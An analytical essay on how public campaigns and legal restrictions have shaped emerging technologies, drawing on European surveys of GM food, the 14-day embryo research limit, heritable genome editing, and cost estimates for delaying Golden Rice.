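Campaigners can object to injustice or lack of consent before a technology has done any physical harm. The Saami Council, for example, objected that nobody had consulted the Sámi. Lack of consent was also the most common complaint about genetically modified food. In a 2001 survey that Bonny reports, 95 per cent of Europeans wanted the right to choose whether to eat it, while 56 per cent thought it dangerous. The sociologist William Gamson argued in *Talking Politics* (1992) that people join movements when they are angry at somebody in particular, and warnings about distant risks rarely provoke that anger.

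Appeals to nature or dignity worked well against human cloning, but they are less decisive than they look, because many people will evidently agree that something is unnatural without wanting to stop it. Gaskell (2000) reports in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* that 90 per cent of opponents of genetically modified food agreed that it threatened the natural order, as did half of its firmest supporters.

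Expert warnings can have a large effect before other experts have checked them. In August 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on British television that genetically modified potatoes had damaged the immune systems of rats. He had not yet published the work, and his institute suspended him. On 12 February 1999 *The Guardian* printed a letter from 22 scientists about his research. Modified food then led the national news for eight to ten days (Durant and Lindsey, *The 'Great GM Food Debate'*, 2000). The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, later judged his experiments flawed.

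### What the Eurobarometer surveys measured

The best evidence on European opinion comes from the Eurobarometer, a series of surveys for the European Commission. Interviewers questioned 16,082 people aged 15 and over in 1999, about 1,000 in each country. They described modified food as the use of biotechnology in making food, for example to make it "higher in protein, keep longer or change the taste". People then said how far they agreed that it was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and that it should be encouraged.

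Gaskell counted people as opponents only if they thought modified food was risky, not useful, not acceptable and not worth encouraging. Supporters thought it useful, acceptable and worth encouraging, whether or not they thought it risky. Gaskell excluded everyone who skipped a question or gave another combination of answers, and called the rest the "decided public".

The table shows the percentage of people with a decided view who opposed genetically modified food, calculated from the levels of support reported in *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006).

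| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 46 | 65 | 70 | 71 |
| Greece | 51 | 81 | 76 | 88 |
| Britain | 33 | 53 | 37 | 52 |
| Austria | 69 | 70 | 53 | 75 |
| Netherlands | 22 | 25 | 35 | 52 |

Some later accounts give 51 per cent for Britain in 1999, but both reports support 53. Opposition rose in all 15 countries between 1996 and 1999, and by ten points or more in nine of them. If about 500 people in a country belonged to the decided public, the margin of error on a change between two surveys is roughly six points. The British, French and Greek increases are much too large to be due to chance, while Austria's one-point increase is well within the margin of error.

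These percentages cover only the decided public, which shrank across the EU from 52 to 45 per cent of everyone interviewed. Opponents rose from 39 to 53 per cent of the decided public. As shares of everyone interviewed, opponents rose only from 20 to 24 per cent, while supporters fell from 32 to 21 per cent. The bigger change was therefore a loss of support, and many of the people who stopped supporting the technology seem to have become unsure or given mixed answers.

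British polls by MORI show a similar pattern. MORI's *GM Food Opposition Continues* (2003) puts opposition at 50 per cent in 1996, 58 per cent in 1998 and 46 per cent in June 2003, while support fell from 31 to 14 per cent. Campaign groups sponsored the early polls, and MORI conducted the first by telephone and the others face to face, so small differences between them are unreliable.

Question wording can change the apparent size of the opposition. In 2001, 71 per cent of Europeans agreed with the statement "I do not want this kind of food" about genetically modified food. A year later an American polling organisation gave people answers that included a reason, such as harm to health or the environment. In that poll, according to Pew Research Center's *Broad Opposition to Genetically Modified Foods*, 89 per cent of French people said that scientifically altering fruit and vegetables was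 bad. A campaign can truthfully quote either figure, but a politician who wants to know how many voters care should look at what people do.

### Did mad cow disease and Dolly cause the shift?

Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep both made news shortly before opposition to modified crops rose. AI Impacts lists both as warning signs for the crops, though it rates their relevance as low. The exact dates weaken the connection. The 1996 Eurobarometer interviews took place in October and November, more than six months after the announcement about beef, so the 1996 figures already included any immediate effect. Mad cow disease could explain the later rise only if its effect was delayed. MORI's first poll found half of Britons opposed in December 1996, two months before the news about Dolly.

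Attitudes to biotechnology in general had been worsening for even longer. Gaskell and colleagues use an index of optimism: among people with an opinion, the percentage who expect a technology to improve life minus the percentage who expect it to make life worse. The index for biotechnology fell from 70 in 1991 to 47 in 1993 in Greece, and from 42 to 17 in Germany.

Dolly the cloned sheep is the weaker explanation for the rise in opposition to modified crops. Gaskell describes how newspapers moved within three days from cloned sheep to eugenics and designer babies, which might have turned people against genetic science as a whole. But between 1996 and 1999, opposition among the decided public rose from 21 to 34 per cent for modified crops, compared with 7 to 8 per cent for genetic testing and 9 to 13 per cent for genetically engineered medicines. Americans read about Dolly too, yet Bonny reports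 that their willingness to buy modified food declined only a little between 1997 and 2002, though most of the survey questions mentioned the food's advantages.

Mad cow disease fits the pattern better because the change was largest for food. But it does not explain the differences between countries. Britain had by far the most cases of BSE, but opposition rose more in Greece and Luxembourg. Gaskell suggests that an intensive national campaign, which led to supermarket boycotts of modified food, may explain the rise in Greece. Dutch opposition rose by 17 points between 2002 and 2005, long after both events.

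Between the two surveys, the first American shipments also arrived, campaigners expanded their efforts, newspapers took up Pusztai's claims and supermarkets withdrew modified ingredients. Gaskell's team found in British focus groups that the withdrawals confirmed people's suspicions. Five governments had also promised to block approvals five months before the later interviews, which Allum, Bauer and colleagues date to November 1999 in *Biotechnology and the European public*. Some of the opposition may therefore have been a response to the politicians.

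The evidence for the effect of news coverage is more direct. *The media and genetically modified foods* (Frewer, Miles and Marsh, 2002) reports data on British attitudes before, during and after the intense reporting of spring 1999. People saw more risk while the coverage lasted and less once it faded, but their opinion of the benefits fell and did not recover. Their trust in regulators did not change. Mad cow disease probably made Europeans readier to believe a warning about food, but the surveys can't separate its effect from those of the campaign and the news coverage.

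### Opinions on a technology few people have heard of

Surveys on solar geoengineering mostly record people's reactions to a description they have just read. In *Public understanding of solar radiation management* (2011), Mercer, Keith and Sharp questioned 3,105 people in the United States, Canada and Britain. Only 8 per cent could correctly define "geoengineering", though 45 per cent could correctly define the largely self-explanatory term "climate engineering". After respondents had read about the idea, 72 per cent supported research into it.

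Support for a technology depends partly on how it is described. In *Like artificial trees?*, Corner and Pidgeon (2015) gave 412 British people different accounts of geoengineering, and those who read comparisons with natural processes were more likely to support it. A campaign could presumably reduce support by describing a geoengineering balloon as a chemical release. Many people already hold a false belief about geoengineering. Tingley and Wagner (2017) found that about 10 per cent of Americans thought the chemtrails theory was completely true and another 20 to 30 per cent thought it was somewhat true.

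Baum, Fritz and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 30,000 people in 30 countries and found that people in poorer countries were generally more favourable to climate intervention than those in richer ones. Campaigners who say they speak for the global South may be right about several of its governments, but this survey does not show that the public there agrees. It is also not strong evidence of a mandate for tests, since most respondents probably had no opinion on the subject before they were surveyed.

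### Stunts, allies and trampled crops

Small numbers of activists drew a lot of attention to the campaign against genetically modified crops. Some occupied Monsanto's offices dressed as superheroes, and others undressed at the World Food Summit in Rome. The campaign seems to have had no marches of tens of thousands in the late 1990s. Stunts are cheap and give newspapers a photograph, which is useful when there is no damage to photograph, but their effect depends on editors already being interested. Durant and Lindsey note that two British supermarket chains introduced tomato paste made from modified tomatoes in 1995 and 1996, which sold fairly well despite objections from campaign groups.

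Allies can supply credibility that a protest group lacks. In late 1999, Europeans most often named consumer organisations and doctors as doing a good job for society on genetically modified organisms, followed by the media and environmental groups. Industry was the only group that more people rated badly than well. A consumer organisation making the same argument as an environmental group could therefore probably reach people who distrusted environmentalists. An indigenous organisation can object on behalf of people who live where a test would happen.

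Alliances and publicity can also benefit the campaigners. Bonny reports that the issue rescued Greenpeace's French branch from serious financial trouble. An organisation in that position has a reason to continue the campaign whatever the evidence turns out to be.

Destroying trial plots puts pressure directly on researchers, whether or not the public approves. The French biologist Marcel Kuntz (2012) counted about 80 attacks in Europe on trials run by universities and public institutes. His count leaves out attacks on company trials, so the total must be higher. Extra security for one British wheat trial cost £180,000. Field trials in the EU fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

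The attacks surely discouraged some researchers, but they cannot explain the whole decline. A company had little reason to test a crop in Europe while governments were refusing to approve any. To separate the two causes, someone would have to compare trials with the same market prospects but different risks of attack.

Destruction can also remove evidence that would have helped the campaign. In July 1999 Greenpeace activists cut down modified maize in Norfolk, and a jury acquitted them the following year. Activists later damaged some of the fields in Britain's large farm-scale trials, but enough survived to produce results in 2003. Fields of modified beet and spring oilseed rape had fewer weeds and seeds for wildlife to eat than fields of the ordinary crops, while fields of modified maize had more. The findings gave opponents their best evidence yet against two of the three crops.

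### Experiments on disruptive protest

Experiments on disruption have mostly measured what people think of protesters after reading about them. In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments in which people read about protests of varying severity, for causes including animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. Blocking roads or vandalising property reduced support for the movement, partly because readers identified less with the protesters.

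A radical group may still help its more moderate allies. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this in two experiments with 2,772 people, on animal rights and climate change. A moderate group gained support when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, apparently because it looked more reasonable by comparison. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same British people before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't prove that the protest caused the change.

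These results are compatible, since a road blockade can reduce support for its organisers while increasing support for other groups in the same movement. None of the studies concerned a technology that was not yet in use. Most participants already had opinions about animals, Trump or the climate, but a protest may be the first thing someone hears about an unfamiliar technology. Its effect on their opinion could then be larger, in either direction.

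### How in vitro fertilisation became ordinary

Early hostility to a technology can disappear within a few years, as it did with in vitro fertilisation (IVF). In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg in a dish and place the embryo in a woman's womb. In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans said such techniques were against God's will. In 1971, Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, who were developing the treatment. The same year, Leon Kass, who later chaired President Bush's bioethics council, argued that doctors could not ethically attempt it because nobody could know beforehand whether the child would be healthy.

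Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born healthy in July 1978. In a Gallup poll the next month, about 60 per cent of Americans approved of the procedure, and Kass himself soon softened his position. In 2024 Pew Research Center found that 70 per cent of Americans thought access to IVF was a good thing and 8 per cent thought it was a bad thing. Support rose between the two polls, but the questions differed, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

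Modified food has not gained public acceptance as IVF did. *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms*, a recent review, reports that people still mostly reject it, although no approved product is known to have harmed anyone. The most likely reason is that IVF gave infertile couples something they badly wanted, while shoppers gained almost nothing from modified soya. Gaskell found that people accepted risks from biotechnology when they could see a substantial benefit, as with medicines, and seldom otherwise. Early polls can't measure a benefit that nobody has received yet, so a campaign against a technology with obvious future users will probably lose some supporters when the first users appear on television.

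## Keeping a restriction once the technology works

The public accepted IVF within a few years, but the procedure also left living human embryos in laboratory dishes, and governments had to decide what scientists could do with them. Many allowed scientists to grow embryos for no more than 14 days. No laboratory came near that limit for more than 30 years, so its early history is weak evidence of what happens when a restriction stops people from doing something they otherwise could. The last ten years provide better evidence, as does the ban on editing genes that a child would pass on, which one scientist has already broken.

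### Why early restrictions are cheap

A restriction takes away only what people would otherwise have done. When the 14-day limit was new, scientists could keep a human embryo alive for only five or six days, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025). The limit was eight or nine days beyond that, so it stopped no work they were able to do. The biologist Lovell-Badge (2022), in *The 14-day rule*, lists this among the reasons for choosing it. Researchers also benefited, because a law that forbade work on older embryos implied that they could work on younger ones.

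A cheap restriction can look successful for a long time without doing anything. Suppose that a rule has no effect, and that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody is able and willing to do what it forbids. The chance of 30 years without a breach is

$$0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$$

so a useless rule would usually look as good as an effective one. If the yearly chance is 20 per cent, a useless rule has only an 11 per cent chance of lasting ten years. Ten quiet years under pressure are therefore much better evidence than 30 years without any.

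Nobody can measure that yearly chance directly, but signs that it has risen include scientists stopping work at the limit instead of well before it, regulators refusing applications for permission, and companies starting to lobby to change the rule or look for a country without one. If none of this is happening, the rule is probably not stopping anyone.

### The 14-day limit

An American government advisory board proposed the 14-day limit on human embryo research in 1979, and a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock endorsed it in 1984. At around 14 or 15 days an embryo develops the primitive streak, a groove that marks the beginning of the body's layout. After that it can no longer split into twins, so the committee could treat the streak as the start of a definite individual, though it did not claim that an embryo suddenly gains moral status on that day. Warnock also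 thought a number would be easy to enforce, since "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records" (quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, 2026).

Opponents of embryo research wanted to ban it entirely. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for the principle of a bill to do so, but the bill ran out of time. The 1990 Act instead allowed research under licence. Anyone who keeps an embryo past 14 days, or past the appearance of the primitive streak if that comes first, faces up to ten years in prison. Other countries copied the limit, and Chan's *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* (2018) finds a version of it in almost every country whose rules expressly permit embryo research.

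In 2016 teams at Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York grew embryos for about twice as long as before. They reached 14 days according to one Nuffield briefing, and 12 or 13 according to another. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* reports that both teams stopped out of respect for an international norm, and that the British team was also bound by law. The American team's decision is the best evidence that the limit deters people even where they can't be prosecuted for breaking it. The evidence is modest, though, because the team gave up only whatever further days the embryos would have survived.

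The Nuffield Council on Bioethics looked for studies of human embryos grown past the 14-day limit and found none, even from places where the law might allow them. This may be partly because the work is difficult. Scientists have kept monkey embryos alive for about 27 days, but they do not know whether the same methods would work for human ones. Much research also needs far less time. A Cambridge team that switched off a single gene in human embryos kept them for at most six and a half days, according to RMF24's *Odkryto gen kluczowy dla rozwoju ludzkiego embrionu*.

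Pressure to change the rule began almost at once. *The beginning of becoming a human* counts at least one article a year since 2016 proposing a later limit. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many laboratories follow, stopped listing the growth of embryos beyond 14 days as prohibited research, according to The Hastings Center. The society recommended public discussion, and case-by-case review in countries where the law and public opinion allowed it. In 2024 Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, recommended extending the limit to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*.

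Researchers want the extra two weeks because they know little about development between 14 and 28 days, when some birth defects begin. They can study tissue from miscarriages and abortions from about 28 days, but they have almost nothing to study from the two weeks before. The public may not object. In a 2017 YouGov poll of 1,740 British people, 48 per cent favoured a 28-day limit, 19 per cent wanted to keep 14 days and 10 per cent wanted no embryo research at all.

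In 2026 the British limit is still 14 days. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics says that scientists now destroy embryos at that point because the law requires it, and no longer because of technical limits. The law is therefore holding while it stops work that some scientists want to do, but it has been under this pressure for only about ten of its 36 years. The Council planned to publish a full review in the autumn, based partly on a meeting of more than 100 members of the public.

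### Embryo models

Scientists can now use stem cells, without an egg or sperm, to build structures that resemble parts of an embryo. A limit that counts days from fertilisation is hard to apply to these embryo models. Some already resemble parts of an 18- to 21-day embryo, although they lack other parts, such as the region where the brain develops. A scientist can therefore study something like the forbidden stage without keeping any embryo for 14 days.

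British law does not regulate embryo models, and since 2024 scientists have had only a voluntary code. Scientific American reported in 2021 that some researchers stopped growing their models at 14 days anyway, because they were unsure what their colleagues would accept.

Australia has the opposite problem. Its law defines an embryo partly by what it could become, and in 2021 the regulator decided that one kind of embryo model met that definition. According to Nuffield, the decision has effectively halted such research there. Nuffield wants British law to state that embryo models are not embryos, and to ban implanting them in a woman or an animal.

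The case for treating embryo models differently from embryos is that a model probably cannot become a baby. The bioethicist Insoo Hyun said in Harvard Gazette's *You're getting a divorce. What happens to the frozen embryo?* (2026) that the technology has not reached that point. But scientists are trying to make the models more complete, and the argument weakens as they succeed.

### Heritable genome editing

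Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo so that the resulting child can pass the change on. Several governments banned it long before anyone could do it precisely with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool introduced in 2012. Germany made it a crime in 1990, and the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine also prohibits it.

By July 2018 some respected experts were ready to reconsider the restriction on heritable genetic changes. Williams reports in *Bioethics Council* that British law banned such changes, while the Nuffield Council called them permissible in some circumstances but did not ask for an immediate change in the law.

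Four months later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the next year. China's health ministry had forbidden starting pregnancies with edited embryos in 2003, but no criminal law specifically covered it, so in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He of practising medicine without a licence. The court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, and two colleagues received lighter sentences. In 2021 China made implanting an edited or cloned embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

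The ban failed to deter He, probably because he expected admiration. He presented his work at an international conference within days. After his prison sentence, anyone tempted to follow him could no longer expect the same. In 2019 the Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos, but he did not go ahead after the health ministry called it premature. No further births are known. Deterrence does not explain all of this, since most scientists also think the procedure is still too dangerous to try.

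The births led to several calls for a moratorium. According to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026), the World Health Organization called editing embryos irresponsible. Eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries proposed in *Nature* in March 2019 that governments allow no births from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Each country could then decide for itself after giving public notice and holding a debate. In 2025 three organisations for cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium. Governments have not agreed on a treaty.

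Investors have meanwhile become interested in embryo editing. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three American start-ups that by 2025 were considering editing embryos for pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Preventive has raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics.

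These companies say they want to change the rules before producing any babies. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes how Origin takes stem cells from donated embryos and uses them to test which editing tools can correct a mutation. Tie hopes the data will persuade Congress to let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consider a trial. Preventive's founder says the company has no plans to implant embryos for now and will publish its results before considering trials.

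So the law seems to be deterring births but not investment. Some of its opponents are also easy to sympathize with. NPR interviewed a couple who have invested in Origin and given it three embryos. The wife had most of her large intestine removed at 13 because of an inherited condition that leads to cancer. Some couples like them can already use IVF to select an unaffected embryo, but this couple had only one healthy embryo, and the pregnancy ended in a miscarriage.

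### Who has to act

The 14-day limit is protected in the same way as Britain's list of permitted embryos, because growing an embryo past 14 days stays illegal until the law is changed. When the HFEA recommended extending the limit, it acknowledged that only Parliament can do so. The limit could therefore remain just because Parliament is busy with other matters.

American research funding is an extreme example, which Kheriaty, an opponent of research that destroys embryos, recounts in *On Embryo-Destructive Research*. In the late 1970s, federal rules required an ethics board to review any government-funded project on embryos in the laboratory. The board endorsed such research in principle, but its charter expired before it approved any project, and nobody set it up again. The lack of a board blocked federal funding until 1993. Opponents therefore kept a restriction for more than a decade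 without having to win a vote on it, for reasons that had little to do with the merits of the research.

When a rule is hard to repeal, the first sign of trouble is often a new interpretation. In 1996 Congress banned federal money for research in which embryos are destroyed. Two years later scientists obtained stem cells from human embryos. Although Congress had not changed the ban's wording, the health department's lawyers decided that it covered only the destruction, so the government could fund work on the cells as long as somebody else had paid to obtain them. Another warning sign is a proposal to move a decision from a legislature to a regulator that already favours loosening the restriction.

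### Prison sentences and funding conditions

Criminal law applies to everyone in the country, including people with private money. It may give a scientist's colleagues a reason to refuse to help, since they could go to prison too. But a long maximum sentence is no use if nobody looks for offences. Britain requires laboratories to keep records that inspectors can check, so a decline in inspections would be an early warning that enforcement is weakening. Another would be prosecutors having to use an unrelated offence, as in He Jiankui's case.

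A funding condition is easier to pass than a criminal ban because it carries no prison sentence, and universities that depend on public grants have a strong reason to obey it. But it doesn't restrict companies that don't seek those grants. The American ban on funding embryo research, for example, does not stop Origin or Preventive from testing their editing tools on embryos. So private investment is the clearest sign that a funding condition is losing its effect, and it can appear years before a product does.

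### Review dates

A review date makes a restriction easier to accept, because opponents know they will get another chance to challenge it. It also requires someone to look at new evidence. France revises its bioethics laws every few years. It banned embryo research in 1994, and in 2004 it allowed exceptions for five years. In 2013, between scheduled reviews, it replaced the ban with a system of permits. The 2021 revision set a 14-day limit on growing embryos in the lab. *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) considers what the next revision might change for embryos and embryo models.

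Most of the French changes loosened restrictions, which suggests that regular reviews help those who want fewer of them. Reviews could in principle help the other side too. A criticism of the stem-cell society's 2021 decision, published by the Royal Society of Canada, points out that a public debate could just as well consider shortening the 14-day limit. If a review's terms of reference include only longer limits, the restriction is already at risk.

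A restriction that expires is riskier than one that is reviewed, because it ends unless its supporters win again. Since December 2015, Congress has used a condition in the FDA's annual budget to stop the agency from considering trials of edited embryos. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the condition out, and the full committee put it back about two weeks later. A restriction that expires every year needs a second obstacle behind it. In this case, a company would still have needed the FDA's permission if the condition had lapsed.

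### Professional sanctions

Professional rules can apply in countries that have no relevant law, and they work best on people who depend on the profession. A scientist who grows an embryo for 20 days gains little unless a journal publishes the result, but parents can pay someone to produce a healthy edited baby even if no journal will publish the work.

The weakness of these rules is that the people who write them may want to do the restricted work. Kirstin Matthews, a policy scholar at Rice University, told Scientific American that the ISSCR should have consulted the public before it relaxed the 14-day limit. Campaigners can watch for a practice moving from the prohibited category to one that needs special review. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Dropping Limits, Pushing Envelopes* argues that the society's new categories make this easy. It adds that the guidelines justify growing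 embryos for longer partly on the grounds that this would help develop heritable editing, so loosening one restriction may weaken another.

### Moving to another country

A national ban may send the work abroad, as happened with a treatment that replaces an egg's faulty mitochondrial DNA. In 2016 the New York fertility doctor John Zhang announced the birth of a boy conceived this way. His team had transferred the embryo to the mother in Mexico to avoid American rules. The next year, the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the technique.

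Preventive has considered doing early research in the United Arab Emirates, according to press reports cited in Bibaleze.si's *Otroci po naročilu*. The law professor R. Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics open wherever the rules are looser. The same worry about the 14-day limit on growing embryos has not come true so far, since Nuffield found no laboratory that reported exceeding it. Patients can travel for one treatment and go home, but embryo researchers need a permanent laboratory, a supply of donated embryos and journals willing to publish their work.

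A ban can still be worth keeping when some people go abroad to avoid it, because moving costs money and many scientists and patients will not do it. Some of those who leave would also have lobbied hardest for repeal. But a campaign that responds only once a foreign birth is announced is too late. Companies usually have to find a clinic, hire doctors and arrange to ship embryos first, and a country could require its own clinics to report any embryo they export.

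## Estimating what a mistaken restriction costs

A restriction can last for decades and still be a mistake. A government deciding on a new technology can err by restricting something harmless or by allowing something harmful.

People harmed by a product that a government allowed can see doctors, hire lawyers and talk to reporters, but people harmed by a mistaken restriction seldom know it. If a law keeps a nutritious food off the market, nobody can say which sick children the food would have kept healthy. Nobody can collect data on a product that is not in use, so researchers have to estimate the loss with a model, assuming how well the product would have worked and how many people would have used it.

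### When a halt pays for itself

Suppose a new pesticide has a 10 per cent chance of causing serious, irreversible damage. If it is harmless, farmers gain $100 million a year for ten years, until something better replaces it. If it is harmful, the damage exceeds the gains by $4 billion, no matter when farmers start using it. The government can allow the pesticide now, ban it, or delay it for two years while scientists run field tests. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

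| Decision | If harmless (90%) | If harmful (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow now | +1,000 | −4,000 | +500 |
| Ban permanently | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halt, and the tests give a clear answer | +800 | 0 | +720 |
| Halt, get no answer, then allow | +800 | −4,000 | +320 |

The halt costs an expected $180 million in lost benefits, and a clear answer avoids an expected $400 million of damage. The halt is therefore worthwhile only if

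$$r \times p \times D > (1-p) \times b \times T$$

where $r$ is the chance that the halt produces the answer, $p$ is the chance of harm, $D$ is the damage, $b$ is the yearly benefit and $T$ is the length of the halt in years. Here $r$ has to be above 45 per cent. If the chance of harm were only 1 per cent, even a perfect test would not justify the wait.

A halt that also stops field tests brings $r$ close to zero. Researchers say the same about blocking small outdoor climate tests. Officials who refused approval for lack of evidence will still lack it two years later, so the halt may become a permanent ban that nobody decided on, at an expected cost of $500 million.

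During Europe's halt on genetically modified crops, Britain ran farm-scale trials while companies held off commercial growing, and learned how the crops affected wildlife. But the halt also prevented people from gathering other information, because field trials became much rarer across the EU.

### Safety reviews of modified crops

In 2016 a committee of the American National Academies published a review of about 900 studies of genetically modified crops. It found no substantiated evidence that food from the approved crops was less safe than ordinary food. The committee also compared long-term trends in cancer, obesity and other conditions in North America, where people had eaten modified food since the 1990s, with those in Western Europe, where people mostly had not because Europe had been more cautious. It found no difference that it could attribute to the food. The committee did find that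 weeds resistant to weedkillers had become a serious problem on farms.

Some researchers reject such conclusions. *No scientific consensus on GMO safety* (Hilbeck et al., 2015), a statement with about 300 signatories, argued that there were too few long-term studies and that a finding about one crop does not carry over to another.

The public argument is often about who bears the burden of proof. The Tribune's *Nobel laureate urges India to reconsider stance on genetically modified crops* quotes the laureate, Richard Roberts, as saying that nobody had demonstrated a safety problem with the crops in 35 years. TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears* quotes a Greenpeace campaigner as saying that they "have never been proven safe". Both statements can be true, because no amount of research can prove that a food is harmless. After three decades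 of consumption, a large effect on health seems unlikely, though a small one would be hard to detect.

The reviews weaken the health argument for continuing the halt, but they do not show that starting it was unreasonable, because European ministers had much less of this evidence in 1999.

### Golden Rice in India

The best-known estimate of the harm done by delay concerns Golden Rice. Rice plants make beta-carotene in their leaves but not in the grain, and the body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A. In 1999 scientists had a prototype with two added genes that made the grain produce it too. According to the World Health Organization, vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year, and about half of them die within 12 months of losing their sight.

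Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated what ten years without the rice had cost India:

1. They took from earlier research an estimate that the deficiency costs India about 2.3 million healthy life years annually, counting both early deaths and years of illness or disability.
2. They used that research's pessimistic scenario, in which the rice would save about 204,000 of those years annually.
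3. They valued each healthy year at $500, subtracted about $20 million for publicity and plant breeding, and discounted future amounts by 3 per cent a year.
4. They compared the benefits of starting in 2002 with those of starting in 2012.

The benefits came to $2.76 billion with the early start and $2.06 billion with the late one, so the delay cost about $707 million. The health loss was 1.42 million healthy life years, or 2.04 million without discounting. The dollar figure depends almost entirely on valuing a healthy life year at $500, an amount chosen because it was low. At $5,000, the dollar loss would be about ten times as large.

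The paper also contains a figure of $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year, which is easy to mistake for the loss. It is an estimate of how much harm the Indian government must have feared from the rice to make waiting look sensible. If new information may arrive, a government can rationally wait when the feared cost is above

$$G^* = N \times \frac{\mu + (1-q)h}{\mu + h}$$

where $N$ is the net benefit of $2.76 billion, $\mu$ is the discount rate, $q$ is the chance that the fears prove groundless and $h$ is the yearly rate at which an answer arrives. Wesseler and Zilberman set $q$ at 0.5 and $h$ at 0.1, which means an average wait of ten years. The fraction is then 0.614, which gives $1.7 billion.

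The fraction gets smaller as $h$ rises, so a smaller fear is enough to justify waiting when an answer seems near. Wesseler and Zilberman conclude that opponents benefit from raising new concerns shortly before a decision. But they infer the government's fears from its delay, and India might also have waited because it had no usable rice to approve.

### Doubts about the 2002 start

If breeders could not have produced a usable variety before 2012, the opposition caused India no losses in the decade the estimate covers. According to WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020), the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover call it "silly" to claim that the rice was basically ready in 2002. They point out that as late as 2017 the International Rice Research Institute, which was developing the rice, said it still had to breed suitable varieties,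 get them approved and show that they improved people's vitamin A levels. The Ecologist's *Golden rice* reports that after more than 14 years of breeding in the Philippines, the best varieties still yielded less than otherwise identical rice.

Indian breeders had worse trouble when they crossed the added genes into Swarna, a widely grown Indian variety. *Molecular and Functional Characterization of GR2-R1 Event Based Backcross Derived Lines* (Bollinedi, Gopala Krishnan and colleagues, 2017) reports that the plants had plenty of beta-carotene but were dwarfed and pale, with far less grain. The inserted DNA had landed inside one of the rice's own genes.

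Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that regulation helped to cause such failures. Regulators approve each insertion of the genes, called an event, separately, and each needs its own expensive testing. Breeders therefore mostly crossed one event at a time into local varieties, when they could have tried many in parallel, and they lost years if that event turned out badly.

This reply is plausible, but it puts much of the blame on the approval system, which would have existed in some form without any campaign. It also does not show that parallel breeding would have produced a good variety by 2002. The yield problem could be solved, since *Development and Field Evaluation of Near-Isogenic Lines of GR2-EBRRI dhan29 Golden Rice* reports that lines bred in Bangladesh from a different event yielded about as much as the ordinary variety at several sites. A later start date would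 make the estimate much more convincing.

Other critics say vitamin supplements and better diets can do the same job. Wesseler and Zilberman accept that these measures have reduced deficiency in places such as the Philippines, but say it persists in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa and that the rice would be a cheap part of the solution. It is also uncertain how much of the beta-carotene would survive months of storage, or how well badly undernourished children would convert it to vitamin A.

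In the Philippines, the restriction has clearly stopped a crop that was ready for planting. The rice passed safety assessments in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States in 2018, according to its Philippine developer, PhilRice, and in July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve commercial planting. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit after a challenge by Greenpeace and others. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reports that the ruling was still in force that December while the Supreme Court reviewed it. The ruling did not end all approvals of modified rice. Regulators approved a variety with extra iron and zinc in April 2026, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026).

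Because deficiency in the Philippines has fallen, the harm to health from each year of delay there is probably well below the Indian estimate. Farmers also might not have planted much of the rice. Stone and Glover, who drew on surveys and interviews with more than 115 Philippine rice farmers, think its backers have made flawed assumptions about how much farmers would plant.

### Emissions from European farming

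Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim (2022) estimated how much greenhouse gas Europe could have avoided by growing genetically modified crops. They considered five major crops, including maize and soya, and assumed that European farmers would have adopted the modified varieties about as widely as American farmers. Higher yields would let Europe import less from countries where farmers clear forest. The estimated reduction was 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, or 7.5 per cent of the EU's farm emissions, according to University of Bonn (2022). The Breakthrough Institute's *The Environmental Case for Genetically Engineered Crops* compares this to the emissions of the EU's most polluting power plant. Two of the three researchers worked at that institute, a think tank that favours technological answers to environmental problems.

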